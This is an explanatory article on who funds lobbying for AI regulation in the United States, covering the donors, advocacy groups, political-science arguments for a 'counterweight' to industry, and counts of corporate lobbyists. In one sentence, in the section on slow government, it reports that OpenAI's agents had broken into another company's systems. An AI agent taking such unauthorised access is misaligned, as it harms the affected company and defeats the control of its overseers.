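# Philanthropic funding of lobbying for AI regulation

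## Who pays for lobbying in favour of AI regulation, and what does the money buy?

Foundations and rich individuals, mostly in the United States, pay non-profit groups to press lawmakers for rules on artificial intelligence. This funding grew out of grants for AI safety research, which became substantial around 2015, and by the 2026 midterm elections it had expanded to professional lobbyists, advertising and campaign spending. Most of the donors made their fortunes in technology. Many worry about catastrophic AI risk, meaning mass harm from AI through misuse or loss of human control. Others care more about existing harms, such as racial bias, deepfakes and chatbots that endanger children.

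Donors usually argue that everyone has an interest in safe AI but hardly anyone has enough at stake to hire a lobbyist, so without charitable money lawmakers would hear mainly from large companies. Critics answer that rich people have no standing to speak for the public, and that some of these donors own parts of the companies they want to regulate. To judge either claim, it helps to know who the donors are and what their money buys, but this is hard to work out because most of the money in the field does not go to lobbying.

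### What counts as lobbying

Lobbying means communicating with lawmakers or officials to influence specific legislation or rules. Advocacy is any effort to influence policy, including lobbying, research, public campaigns and litigation. A think tank that publishes a paper on chip exports is engaged in advocacy, and it is also lobbying if the paper's author then asks a Senate aide to change a clause in an export bill. The philanthropic firm Omidyar Network engaged in advocacy through litigation by supporting antitrust cases against Google, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025).

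American tax law defines lobbying more narrowly. The IRS, the US tax agency, counts attempts to influence legislation, including ballot initiatives, but not attempts to influence action by executive, judicial or administrative bodies. A group that persuades the Commerce Department to tighten an export rule has therefore lobbied in the ordinary sense but not for tax purposes. The IRS treats a communication as direct lobbying if its principal purpose is to influence legislation and it is made to a legislator, a legislator's employee or another official who helps to formulate the law. Treasury regulations also cover grass roots lobbying, which tries to influence legislation by changing public opinion. The standard example is an advertisement asking viewers to call their senator about a named bill.

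Four kinds of organisation handle the money:

- A 501(c)(3) charity, which takes its name from a section of the tax code, offers donors a tax deduction and may lobby only within limits.
- A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) body that usually gets its money from one family or company, and in general it may not pay for lobbying.
- A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without limit, but its donors get no charitable deduction and it need not name them publicly.
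- A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it acts independently of candidates and names its donors.

### One dollar, from a donor to a draft bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress for about two years and closed in 2025. Its money can be traced unusually fully, from donor to meetings with congressional staffers. CAIP received several grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of the money it gives away from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune as a founding engineer of Skype. CAIP spent its income largely on staff. In the essay *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* ("AIS" is short for AI safety), a former employee counts more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers and eight briefings that reached over 150 of them.

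According to the essay, a congressional office accepted CAIP's edits to a draft bill in three cases. The edits widened the powers of a safety office, secured the financial independence of safety officials, and gave new authority to agencies that could use it well. This is an insider's account that doesn't name the bills, so it is evidence of changes to drafts but not to law. The author concedes that "we don't really know" CAIP's overall impact. The money paid for staff time and possibly for better wording in bills that might never come to a vote.

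At the state level, philanthropic money can be traced to a group that sponsors specific bills. Omidyar Network funds Common Sense Media, a non-profit concerned with children and technology. In 2025 the non-profit sponsored two California bills, which in Sacramento means that it proposed them and campaigned for them. One covered companion chatbots and the other required warning labels on social media. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the chatbot bill and signed the other, Pluribus News reported. The group's founder, James Steyer, credited Omidyar's funding with extending its reach to policymakers and families in California, particularly on chatbots, but his remark does not establish that the grant paid for work on either bill.

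### The funders

The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The encyclopaedia article *Coefficient Giving* traces the arrangement to 2011, when the couple started a foundation, Good Ventures. The foundation's partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and began to operate independently in 2017. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures has typically paid them. Moskovitz moved his stake in the AI company Anthropic to his charity in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

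Coefficient Giving supports only some AI regulation. Its leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that they often find proposed rules on smaller harms too restrictive, and that they are typically sceptical of any rule that would do little about the worst risks. The proposals they value include SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks.

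Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gives less money but has been more willing to pay for lobbying. Besides CAIP, it has supported two other 501(c)(4) groups, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

The Future of Life Institute is both a funder and an advocate. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and it later received a very large donation from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It has its own 501(c)(4) arm and has made a grant to Encode. In February 2026 it was behind an $8 million advertising campaign for AI regulation, reported at its launch in *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026).

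Other foundations focus on the harms AI is already causing. The best known is Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Axios' *Philanthropists offer $30M for more inclusive AI* reports that in late 2023 it set aside $30 million to give immediate AI risks priority over existential ones, a choice based partly on focus groups. One of the first recipients was the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation. The institute was to tell Congress and state legislatures about workers' experiences of AI. A month before Omidyar Network committed the money, Vice President Kamala Harris had announced that ten foundations would commit more than $200 million to AI in the public interest.

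Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe two related communities. One, AI ethics, concentrates on bias, transparency and power. The other concentrates on extreme risks and has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. They warn that this division oversimplifies, and some advocacy groups do take grants from both camps.

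Employees of AI companies are the newest source of money. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections by mid-October. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and at the non-profit Redwood Research. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), Guardrails Alliance, which has a super PAC and a 501(c)(4), draws on AI workers and two unions of teachers and professors.

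A political network can receive money from both a company and its staff, and the two are easy to confuse. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) with affiliated super PACs, started with $20 million from Anthropic. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Anthropic had given nothing more by the end of June 2026. By November, Gage put the company's total at $40 million, and listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers as donors to the affiliated PACs. The company's $40 million is corporate political spending, while employees' gifts from salary or shares are private giving, even though both support some of the same candidates.

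### The groups they pay

According to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has the largest team in Washington working on the issue. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023 as a 501(c)(4). Its policy researchers and advocates work on current harms, national security and emerging risks. The law does not require ARI to disclose its supporters, but its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network and several individuals. ARI takes no money from for-profit corporations, although Public First, which Carson has also helped to lead, does.

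The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the 501(c)(4) companion of the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit behind a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hundreds of professors and several company heads signed the statement. The fund describes its purpose in national security terms, as keeping the American lead in AI and guarding against threats. In 2025 it focused on chip security, including ways to verify where exported chips end up and more capacity for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls. Its executive director, Varun Krovi, is a former chief of staff on Capitol Hill, according to the fund's *Action Fund Team*. That kind of background is much of what a lobbying budget pays for, because aides are more likely to meet with someone they know.

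Encode, which began as a youth movement called Encode Justice, works on legislation ranging from the annual defence bill in Congress to state bills. With the CAIS Action Fund and Economic Security Project Action, it sponsored California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The conservative watchdog site InfluenceWatch keeps a record of the campaign. Encode works with both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, an unfriendly report, notes that Encode has promoted politicians as far apart as Pete Buttigieg and Marsha Blackburn. The same report covers the Secure AI Project, which concentrates on state legislatures. Its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy.

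The Alliance for Secure AI, which started in 2025, is a charity and so may lobby only within limits. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, says in his Washington Examiner author's note, *Brendan Steinhauser*, that its purpose is to educate policymakers and the public about advanced AI. It has run advertisements with different messages for different political audiences, and it writes a weekly brief for policymakers and staff working on federal and state AI law. It opposed the 2025 attempt to stop states from passing their own AI laws. Most of what it produces is advocacy, and whether an item is also lobbying depends on whether it takes a position on a particular bill.

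### From research grants to elections

The big funders all began by supporting scholarship rather than lobbying. When Open Philanthropy entered the field in 2015, it paid for academic research, new institutions and training, partly because its staff did not know what to lobby for. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI governance programme, wrote in a 2020 post quoted by Berger and Oehlsen that he could not tell whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by shifting development to countries with lower safety standards. Donors worried about ethics also funded scholarship. By 2017 an initiative at MIT and Harvard on the ethics and governance of AI had raised $26 million from Omidyar Network, the Knight and Hewlett foundations, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

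After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 drew legislators' attention to AI, funders made grants for AI policy work. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy began supporting the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with ties to the political right. It later ended the relationship with a final grant of $423,500 for "policy research and advocacy", according to its *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant*. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* announces a 2024 grant of $3 million over two years to ARI, a group that could lobby without limit.

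The change was slower than it appears in summary. CAIP ran out of money and shut down in 2025, while research groups were raising more than ever. Its former employee blames both CAIP's hiring mistakes and funders who set a very high bar for advocacy because they feared clumsy lobbying would make AI safety partisan or lock in a bad law. At the time, the ARI grant was the only one to a 501(c)(4) that the author could find on Open Philanthropy's public list.

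In July 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney as its first managing director of public policy. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Coefficient Giving backed early on. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), the post covers grants on US AI policy, a fund for economic growth and the funder's own government relations. Watney is to take over the American portfolio from Muehlhauser, whose team now concentrates on international policy. Most of the job is grantmaking rather than lobbying. Watney said philanthropy should supply "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and thoughtful people to debate them. Coefficient Giving once doubted whether regulation would help, but it now has a senior executive in Washington to decide which policy work to fund.

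Election spending came last, and the money came largely from donors other than the foundations. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he started giving after he saw the early fundraising of Leading the Future, a super PAC that technology investors and OpenAI's president had financed to oppose AI regulation. Others reacted the same way. Three weeks before the vote, Hashim and Irwin (2026) judged in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the safety PACs had become a major funding force, with help from OpenAI and Anthropic employees. The backers Gage names for these committees are a company, executives, staff, party donors and unions. The shift from funding research to funding elections therefore only partly reflects foundations changing their minds, since many of the election donors had not funded AI policy before.

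### Research money and lobbying money

People on both sides of the argument fail to separate these kinds of spending. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) describes political action committees, philanthropies, research non-profits and advocacy groups as one sprawling network working for a government-mandated slowdown. These groups do share donors, and staff move between them, but counting all of their budgets as political money makes the total many times too high.

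Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Another $68 million went to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. These grants pay for research rather than lobbying, although lobbyists can use such research in their briefings and Epoch's figures often turn up in policy debates.

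Supporters blur the line in the other direction, to show how little money lobbying gets. They cite an estimate that less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. It comes from *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, whose author had just lost a job for lack of such funding, and it covers only direct advocacy of the kind 501(c)(4) groups do. The author used public grant lists, which leave out many political gifts, and gave a 90 per cent confidence range of 1 to 15 per cent. The best guess, 2.5 per cent of roughly $800 million in total spending, comes to about $20 million a year. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives another common figure, roughly 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI safety. That ratio counts people, so it is a poor guide to spending when a single research grant can be $100 million or more.

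It can be hard to tell how much of even a single grant pays for lobbying. Alongside the $3 million for ARI, Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million over the same two years for the similarly named Center for Responsible Innovation. *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support* describes the center's work as issue promotion, policy research and education. A critic might count all $6 million as lobbying money, while a supporter might count only ARI's $3 million. Even the lower figure is probably too high, because ARI also employs researchers and can divide general support as it likes.

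The $20 million estimate also predates the 2026 campaign, in which safety groups and donors spent more than twice that amount on elections alone. Research budgets have grown steeply since the estimate, so the old percentage doesn't show whether the share is now higher or lower.

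## Why do funders say they must pay for lobbying?

The donors' usual case for paying lobbyists, that lawmakers would otherwise hear mainly from large companies, is the counterweight argument. They seldom set it out in full. Most give the conclusion and a reason or two, and the rest has to come from political science, much of it written decades before anyone lobbied about AI. Put together, it runs like this:

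1. Small groups with a lot at stake organise to influence government. Large groups whose members each have a little at stake mostly don't.
2. Lawmakers depend on whoever supplies them with information and labour, so organised groups get more of their effort.
3. Many of the people whom badly regulated AI would harm, including foreigners and future people, cannot organise or vote in the country that makes the rules.
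4. A rich patron can pay for an organisation that such people would never form themselves.
5. Therefore, philanthropists should pay for lobbying on their behalf.

Premises 1 to 4 describe how politics works, so they can't by themselves support a conclusion about what donors should do.

### Five firms and 300 million people

The first premise comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people in a large group will not band together to pursue a common interest, even if all of them are rational and agree on what they want. A law that benefits everyone also benefits the people who did nothing to get it passed, so each person does best by leaving the work to others. Social scientists had often assumed that groups would pursue common interests much as individuals pursue private ones.

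An invented example illustrates how strong the effect is. Suppose a proposed rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and save 300 million people $10 each. Suppose also that a $5 million lobbying campaign for or against the rule would shift its chance of passing by ten percentage points, with each dollar contributing equally.

| | Stake of each | Total stake | Expected return to one party on each dollar it gives |
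|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | $200 million | $1 billion | $4 |
| 300 million people | $10 | $3 billion | $0.0000002 |

On these figures the rule is worth having, because the public would gain three times what the companies would lose. But a single company would have reason to pay for the whole campaign against it, even if the other four gave nothing. Cutting the chance of a $200 million loss by ten percentage points is worth $20 million to that company, far more than the campaign would cost. Olson calls a group with at least one such member "privileged".

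The public as a whole would do better still, spending $5 million for an expected benefit of $300 million, or $60 for every dollar. But that $60 would be spread across everyone. A citizen who gives a dollar can expect to get back one fifty-thousandth of a cent, and will receive the $10 anyway if the rule passes without that dollar. Splitting the $5 million evenly would come to less than two cents per person, which is less than it would cost to ask each person for it.

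Avoiding catastrophic AI risk is worth far more than $10 to each person, but even if the rule were worth $100,000 to everybody, a dollar would return only a fifth of a cent to the donor. In a footnote on utopian movements, Olson allows for an exception in which a person who expects an incalculably large benefit might rationally pay for a tiny increase in its probability. People who think AI could end civilisation are in a similar position, which may partly explain why this cause has any donors.

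Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson argues that they manage it by offering members something besides lobbying. The American Medical Association gave doctors help with malpractice suits and a journal they needed, and its political power was a by-product of those services. It is hard to think of a comparable service for everyone with an interest in safe AI.

Businesses rarely need such inducements because most industries contain few firms. Olson drew on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called pressure politics "essentially the politics of small groups". Schattschneider looked at 421 trade associations in metal products and found that 153 had fewer than 20 members. A federal index of lobbies from the late 1940s listed 1,247 organisations, of which 825 represented business.

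Olson thought an industry has outsized power over questions of special importance to itself. But he saw no reason to think business as a whole dominates broad national questions, because it is another large group with the usual trouble organising. In a 1971 appendix, he also accepted that politicians looking for votes may propose laws that help people who have no lobby. The first premise is therefore stronger for some AI policies than for others. Companies will have a view on the computing threshold above which a developer must report its tests, but few voters ever will. Voters can, however, have opinions about whether the country should slow AI down, and candidates can compete for their votes.

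### What a lobbyist gives a lawmaker

Who organised would matter little if lawmakers could ignore lobbyists. Political scientists used to explain lobbyists' influence either as a trade, in which legislators exchange votes for campaign money, or as persuasion. Neither explanation fits well, because lobbyists mostly talk to legislators who already agree with them. The contributions also look too small for a trade. One study found that farm groups won votes on a 1985 farm bill with extra contributions of only about $180.

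Hall and Deardorff (2006) proposed instead, in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, that lobbyists give legislators free labour. A legislator cares about many issues but has a small staff and little time. A lobbyist who works on one issue and knows it thoroughly can supply research, draft amendments, speeches and information about how others might vote, which lets a legislator who already wanted to work on that issue get more done. In economists' terms, lobbying relaxes the legislator's budget constraint without changing their preferences.

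If a lobbyist writes a speech that a senator was going to give anyway, the office saves some hours and can spend most of them on other things. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a simple grant. They think a matching grant is a better comparison for lobbying in general, because most of a lobbyist's help is useful only if the office puts in work of its own. For example, a legislator who likes an idea for an amendment might tell an aide to drop everything and develop it with the lobbyist. The lobbyist's help lets the office achieve more with each hour it spends on that issue, so the office shifts effort towards it and may do less on some other subject.

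Funders have good reason to like this theory because it explains why groups with no campaign money and few members can still get meetings: what they offer is useful in itself. The theory also fits the Center for AI Policy's account of congressional offices accepting its edits to draft bills. Hall and Deardorff make an exception for close public votes, when lobbyists do try to win over legislators with weak views, but they think this is fairly uncommon.

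The same theory suggests that "counterweight" is slightly misleading. Lobbyists on opposing sides mostly visit different offices, so a safety lobbyist helps allied legislators do more but doesn't cancel out a company's lobbyist, who does the same for the company's allies. An interest with no ally in the legislature gains nothing from lobbying, because its lobbyists have no legislator's effort to support. Aides who work on an AI bill also have less time for other issues, perhaps including causes that have no trade association or billionaire to fund lobbying.

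Hall and Deardorff argue that public interest groups can subsidise legislators, but that this doesn't mean they offset private groups, because the side with more money can still supply more help. On their account, legislators can all be honest and still, as a group, work hardest for the interests that can afford lobbyists.

### The people without a vote

Coefficient Giving's version of the argument dates to 2013, before it separated from GiveWell. In *The Role of Philanthropic Funding in Politics* (2013), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later ran Open Philanthropy, preferred the legislative subsidy model to the idea that lobbyists quietly trade contributions for favours.

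Karnofsky had long been wary of causes that meant opposing other people. He worried that intelligent opponents make success harder to predict, and that ideology can blind a donor in a controversy, so that even a "success" does more harm than good. He kept both worries but became more favourable to political giving because he came to think that one side of an issue often has a structural advantage in money and organisation, and that the side supported by "a consensus of informed humanitarians" might be badly short of both.

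His most vivid example was American farm subsidies. He knew of no good public-welfare argument for many of them, yet they persist because the farm industry is organised and the citizens who pay for them are not. On immigration, he said that many of the people who would gain most from looser rules are not US citizens and so "have no voice in the matter". He also mentioned that existing policies are generally hard to change, which can block badly needed reforms.

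AI policy only partly resembles these examples. Karnofsky could find hardly any case for the other side on farm subsidies, whereas serious people disagree about most AI rules. The advantage of the status quo also helps companies when a legislature considers a new safety requirement, but hurts them when they seek federal preemption, a national law that would override the states' AI laws, because they then have to get a bill passed.

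The immigration example in Karnofsky's essay comes closest to the third premise, but it covers only foreigners. A person in Kenya or Brazil could suffer from a failure of American AI regulation and has no vote in American elections. But foreigners can organise, and their governments can negotiate with the US government or regulate the same companies at home. Future people can do none of this, so they fit the premise best. Donors also know the least about what future people would want, since nobody can ask them whether they would accept slower medical progress in return for a lower risk of catastrophe.

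"Cannot organise or vote" is too strong a claim about Americans alive today. Parents worried about chatbots vote. Workers worried about their jobs have unions, and the AFL-CIO was talking to legislators about AI with Omidyar Network's help. Olson's claim is accurate for these groups, because they could organise but have little individual reason to.

### Who pays for citizen groups

Olson admitted that his theory was "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies, which speak for people other than their own supporters. In the invented example, a donor who pays the full $5 million gets the same $10 as everyone else, so self-interest can't explain the gift. Yet in the 1960s and 1970s Americans founded a great many groups of the kind his theory makes unlikely.

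In 1980 and 1981, the political scientist Jack Walker asked national associations with an interest in public policy where their money came from (Walker 1983, *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*). He sent questionnaires to 913 associations, excluding unions and individual corporations, and received 564 usable replies. Of the citizen groups, which anyone can join regardless of occupation, 89 per cent had received outside money to get started, compared with 34 per cent of groups drawn from profit-making industries and professions.

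Much of this money came from rich people and foundations. About 68 per cent of the citizen groups founded after 1945 had start-up gifts from individuals, and 39 per cent had foundation grants, up from 17 per cent of the older groups. Citizen groups still depended on this support once they were running, as dues made up 36 per cent of their income, compared with 77 per cent for groups in the profit sector. Individuals were more likely than institutions to back a new group when no other patron would.

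This is good evidence that patrons can solve Olson's problem, though Walker could survey only groups that still existed. Nobody knows how many other groups had a patron and failed, or how many interests never found one. Patronage was also not the only reason groups formed. *Toward an Explanation of Public Interest Group Formation and Proliferation* (1996), a survey of 60 founders of public interest groups, credits the spread of affluence and education, and rapid social change.

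Patrons seldom pay for views they dislike. In Walker's sample, 46 per cent of groups with government money wanted government to do more, compared with 21 per cent of groups without it. He also describes Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student movement that had more than 20,000 paying members in 1966 but got most of its income from the United Auto Workers. When its politics moved too far from the union's, the union stopped the grants, and the group's central organisation collapsed almost at once.

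Walker concluded that the mix of interest groups in the United States at any time depends largely on which patrons are available. This supports the fourth premise, but it also complicates the step from that premise to the conclusion, because a patron can get an unorganised group represented but will usually decide which positions are taken on its behalf.

### Market failure, slow government and angry donors

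Coefficient Giving leaders Berger and Oehlsen now argue that philanthropy works well where markets fail, and that companies have weak commercial incentives to invest in AI safety considering how much is at stake. They add that AI's growing economic importance has produced a "well-financed opposition" to many safety efforts.

A market failure is a reason for someone outside the market, usually government, to act. It justifies paying for research that companies neglect. To justify lobbying, a funder also has to explain why government won't correct the failure unprompted. Berger and Oehlsen attribute this to the organised opposition, which is also Olson's argument.

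In a 2026 interview with the news site Semafor, Berger called building guardrails "a really natural role for philanthropy to play" because government would not move as fast, and said that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, he presented philanthropy as a way to pay for public goods until regulators are ready. The grant went to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. This is an example of philanthropy doing a regulator's work in the meantime. Whether donors should also press for laws depends on why government is slow. A well-informed lobbyist could help officials who lack expertise, but if officials are slow because the evidence is disputed, pushing harder would not obviously help.

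The individuals who gave to the 2026 campaigns argue less from economics. Jacob Eliosoff told Curi that he didn't want a repeat of 2024, when he thought cryptocurrency money had gained outsized influence over most candidates' positions on regulation. He worried that politicians would feel they "can't say anything" for fear of a rich and ruthless opponent. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 to the Public First network. He says in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that the industry's political spending worries him and that he wants to "counteract as much of that as I can".

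These donors describe a threat to candidates, which differs somewhat from the problems Olson and Hall and Deardorff describe. A super PAC with enough money may never need to spend it if legislators keep quiet to avoid becoming its target. The remedy also differs, because donors have to show these legislators that money will be available to defend them. Public First Action's organisers similarly told Axios that their fundraising was due to a backlash against attacks on candidates who favour regulation.

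The sums behind this fear are large. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers and their leading figures before the midterms. The total includes donations from Anthropic, which funded the side that supports regulation, so not all of the money was spent against it.

Groups other than philanthropists can also fund opposition to industry spending. Constantin (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance* that the tech workers and unions behind that group had launched a $5 million super PAC to counter more than $100 million of Silicon Valley money. Unions had members and dues long before AI became an issue, so they did not have to organise from scratch.

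### Balance, better debate or the right policy?

"Counterweight" can stand for at least three claims, and donors move between them without much warning. They need different evidence.

The most modest argument is that the lobbying corrects an imbalance. Donors can make this argument without showing that any particular rule is good, but they must show that an interest gets less of a hearing than its size warrants, that the groups they fund actually press for that interest, and that their money doesn't tip the balance too far the other way. A donor who only wants balance should be willing to stop once it is reached, and so needs some idea of what balance would look like.

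Funders also say that the lobbying improves the debate, whichever side turns out to be right. That requires lobbyists to give lawmakers accurate information they would otherwise lack. Some evidence supports this. Hall and Deardorff cite the political scientist Jeffrey Berry, who found that citizen groups see credible research as their main advantage. But if lobbyists mostly talk to their allies, more lobbying gives each side better material without making either side listen to the other.

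Some of Berger and Oehlsen's grants fit the debate claim well. They funded the groups behind two papers that pointed in opposite directions on whether language models help people make biological weapons, and they gave the top prize in an essay contest to work that challenged their views. But this money paid for research, not lobbying. A funder who cared only about the quality of debate would have as much reason to hire a good lobbyist against a rule as for it.

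The boldest claim is that the lobbying promotes the correct policy. A donor who makes it has to argue that the rule would reduce the harm in question, and that the reduction is worth the expense, delay and side effects. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser raised the concern that tighter rules might move development to less careful countries, which is an objection to this claim but not to the claim about balance.

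A donor who corrects a real imbalance in lobbying can still help to pass a bad law. Suppose the rule in the invented example saved each person $2 instead of $10. The public would gain $600 million in total, while the companies would still lose $1 billion, so the rule would do more harm than good. Yet the public would be just as unorganised as before, and the companies just as ready to pay for lobbyists, so the donor would have the same imbalance to correct.

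The premises also don't determine which side the donor should take. Patients who might benefit from a drug discovered with AI are numerous, scattered and unorganised. Many live abroad and some haven't been born. A billionaire could use premises 1 to 4, almost word for word, to justify lobbying against AI regulation on their behalf. Berger and Oehlsen accept part of this, saying that markets can also fail to deliver AI's benefits, such as treatments for neglected diseases. Deciding between the two billionaires requires evidence about the rules, which Olson's theory can't provide.

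Most of the funders seem to make more than one of the claims. Donors told Curi that neither party loyalty nor specific policies were their main motive, which sounds like a concern for balance. Yet Eliosoff gives to candidates who seem open to taking AI risks seriously and could be well placed to pass regulation. Coefficient Giving selects proposals it thinks would reduce the worst risks, so it is making the claim about correct policy. That is a reasonable claim to make, but it has to meet the higher standard of proof.

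### From "unrepresented" to "represented by this donor"

Even if the imbalance in lobbying is real, it doesn't follow that funders are entitled to speak for the underrepresented side. A child who comes to court without a lawyer ought to have one, but this doesn't entitle a spectator to speak for the child. We would want to know whether the spectator understood the child's interests, and who could remove the spectator for doing the job badly.

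Donors are weak on the second point. Members of a union or trade association can vote out its leaders or stop paying dues. Future people and foreigners can't dismiss Coefficient Giving, and neither can most Americans. The power to end a patron-funded group's work lies with its patron, as the student movement discovered. Whether wealth should buy this role is a question about political equality, but the lack of accountability would remain even if all citizens were equally rich and one of them volunteered for the role.

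Donors may also misunderstand the interest they are trying to serve. Karnofsky meant the "consensus of informed humanitarians" to show which side deserved help, and it works reasonably well for farm subsidies. But informed humanitarians disagree about which AI harms matter most and whether a given rule would reduce them. Without a consensus, donors have to rely on their own judgement, so Karnofsky's warning about bias applies fully.

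Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) concedes that other donors could correct the organisation's blind spots, and that policy groups do better with funders who match their political setting, such as right-of-centre donors for a right-of-centre group. Lawmakers evidently judge whom a group speaks for partly by who funds it. With a wider range of donors, any one donor's mistakes would matter less, though none of the donors would be answerable to the people they hope to protect.

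Funders' best reply to the charge that donors usurp the role of representatives comes from the legislative subsidy model. On that view, the legislator, not the donor, represents the public. The lobbyist only helps the legislator do something they already wanted to do, and voters can remove the legislator. This is a fair answer, but donors still choose which of a legislator's many concerns gets free staff, and constituents might have chosen differently.

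When Karnofsky's essay first appeared, as GiveWell's *The role of philanthropic funding in politics*, a reader raised a different objection, that charity is a choice whereas lobbying for foreign aid forces every taxpayer to contribute. Taken literally, this would rule out anyone lobbying for almost any law, but it does identify a difference between grants and lobbying. A mistaken law binds people who never agreed to it, whereas a mistaken research grant mostly wastes the donor's own money.

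Donor-funded lobbying is only one way to respond when an interest is unrepresented. If legislators depend on lobbyists because their offices are short of staff, Congress could hire more staff. A donor could also pay to start a membership organisation and let the members choose its leaders and positions. Both would take years. Funders who prefer to pay lobbyists now believe, as Berger does, that AI is developing too quickly to wait that long.

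## Are large companies really the only other voice?

The counterweight argument depends on the claim that, without the donors' lobbyists, policymakers would hear mainly from large companies. Anyone can check this at least roughly, because organisations that lobby the federal government must report each quarter what they spent and which subjects they raised.

The claim is about half right. Companies do most of the lobbying on AI, and they outspend the groups that philanthropists fund several times over. But many other people lobby too, some without philanthropic support, and the companies don't all want the same thing.

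### Counting lobbyists

The fullest count comes from Public Citizen, a consumer group that itself campaigns for AI regulation. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) searched lobbying disclosures filed with the House of Representatives for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. It found 1,332 people lobbying on these subjects in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, a rise from 11 to 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists.

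Because many lobbyists work for several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted lobbyist-client pairs. Of the 6,110 pairs in 2025, 5,016 (82 per cent) involved a company or a corporate trade group. Unions, universities and advocacy organisations accounted for the other 1,094. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. The 30 biggest employers of AI lobbyists were all corporate, as were 91 of the top 100.

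An earlier Public Citizen count, with a slightly different method, put industry's share at 85 per cent in 2023. The advocacy groups have grown a great deal since then, but so have the other organisations lobbying on AI.

These figures support the donors' premise, with two reservations. One is that much of the corporate lobbying comes from outside the AI industry. Software and services firms account for only about 30 per cent of it, and the rest comes from businesses such as drug makers, retailers, banks and arms manufacturers. The American Hospital Association had as many AI lobbyists as Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models. A hospital lobbyist may have no opinion on whether the largest models need safety tests before release.

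The other reservation is that the count doesn't show which side lobbyists took or how much time they spent on AI. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year of work on Medicare counts the same as one who worked only on AI. Some corporate lobbyists want tighter rules, and some non-corporate ones, particularly those working for universities, may mostly want research money.

There is some evidence of what the corporate majority wanted early on. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported in 2024 that most of the lobbyists at the time wanted to persuade Washington that fears about AI were overblown and that the United States need not copy the European Union, which had just passed its AI Act. Companies had also fought the Act's rules for general-purpose models, but European lawmakers adopted it anyway. So outnumbering the other side doesn't guarantee a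 win, though it may well have affected the law's details.

### Counting dollars

Spending is harder to attribute to AI, because each company reports a single total for all its federal lobbying. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Amazon spent $17.89 million, Alphabet $13.10 million, Microsoft $9.36 million and Nvidia $4.9 million. The five firms spent over $70 million in total, but they lobby on much besides AI, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it went to AI. Meta was still the top spender among the big technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, with $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).
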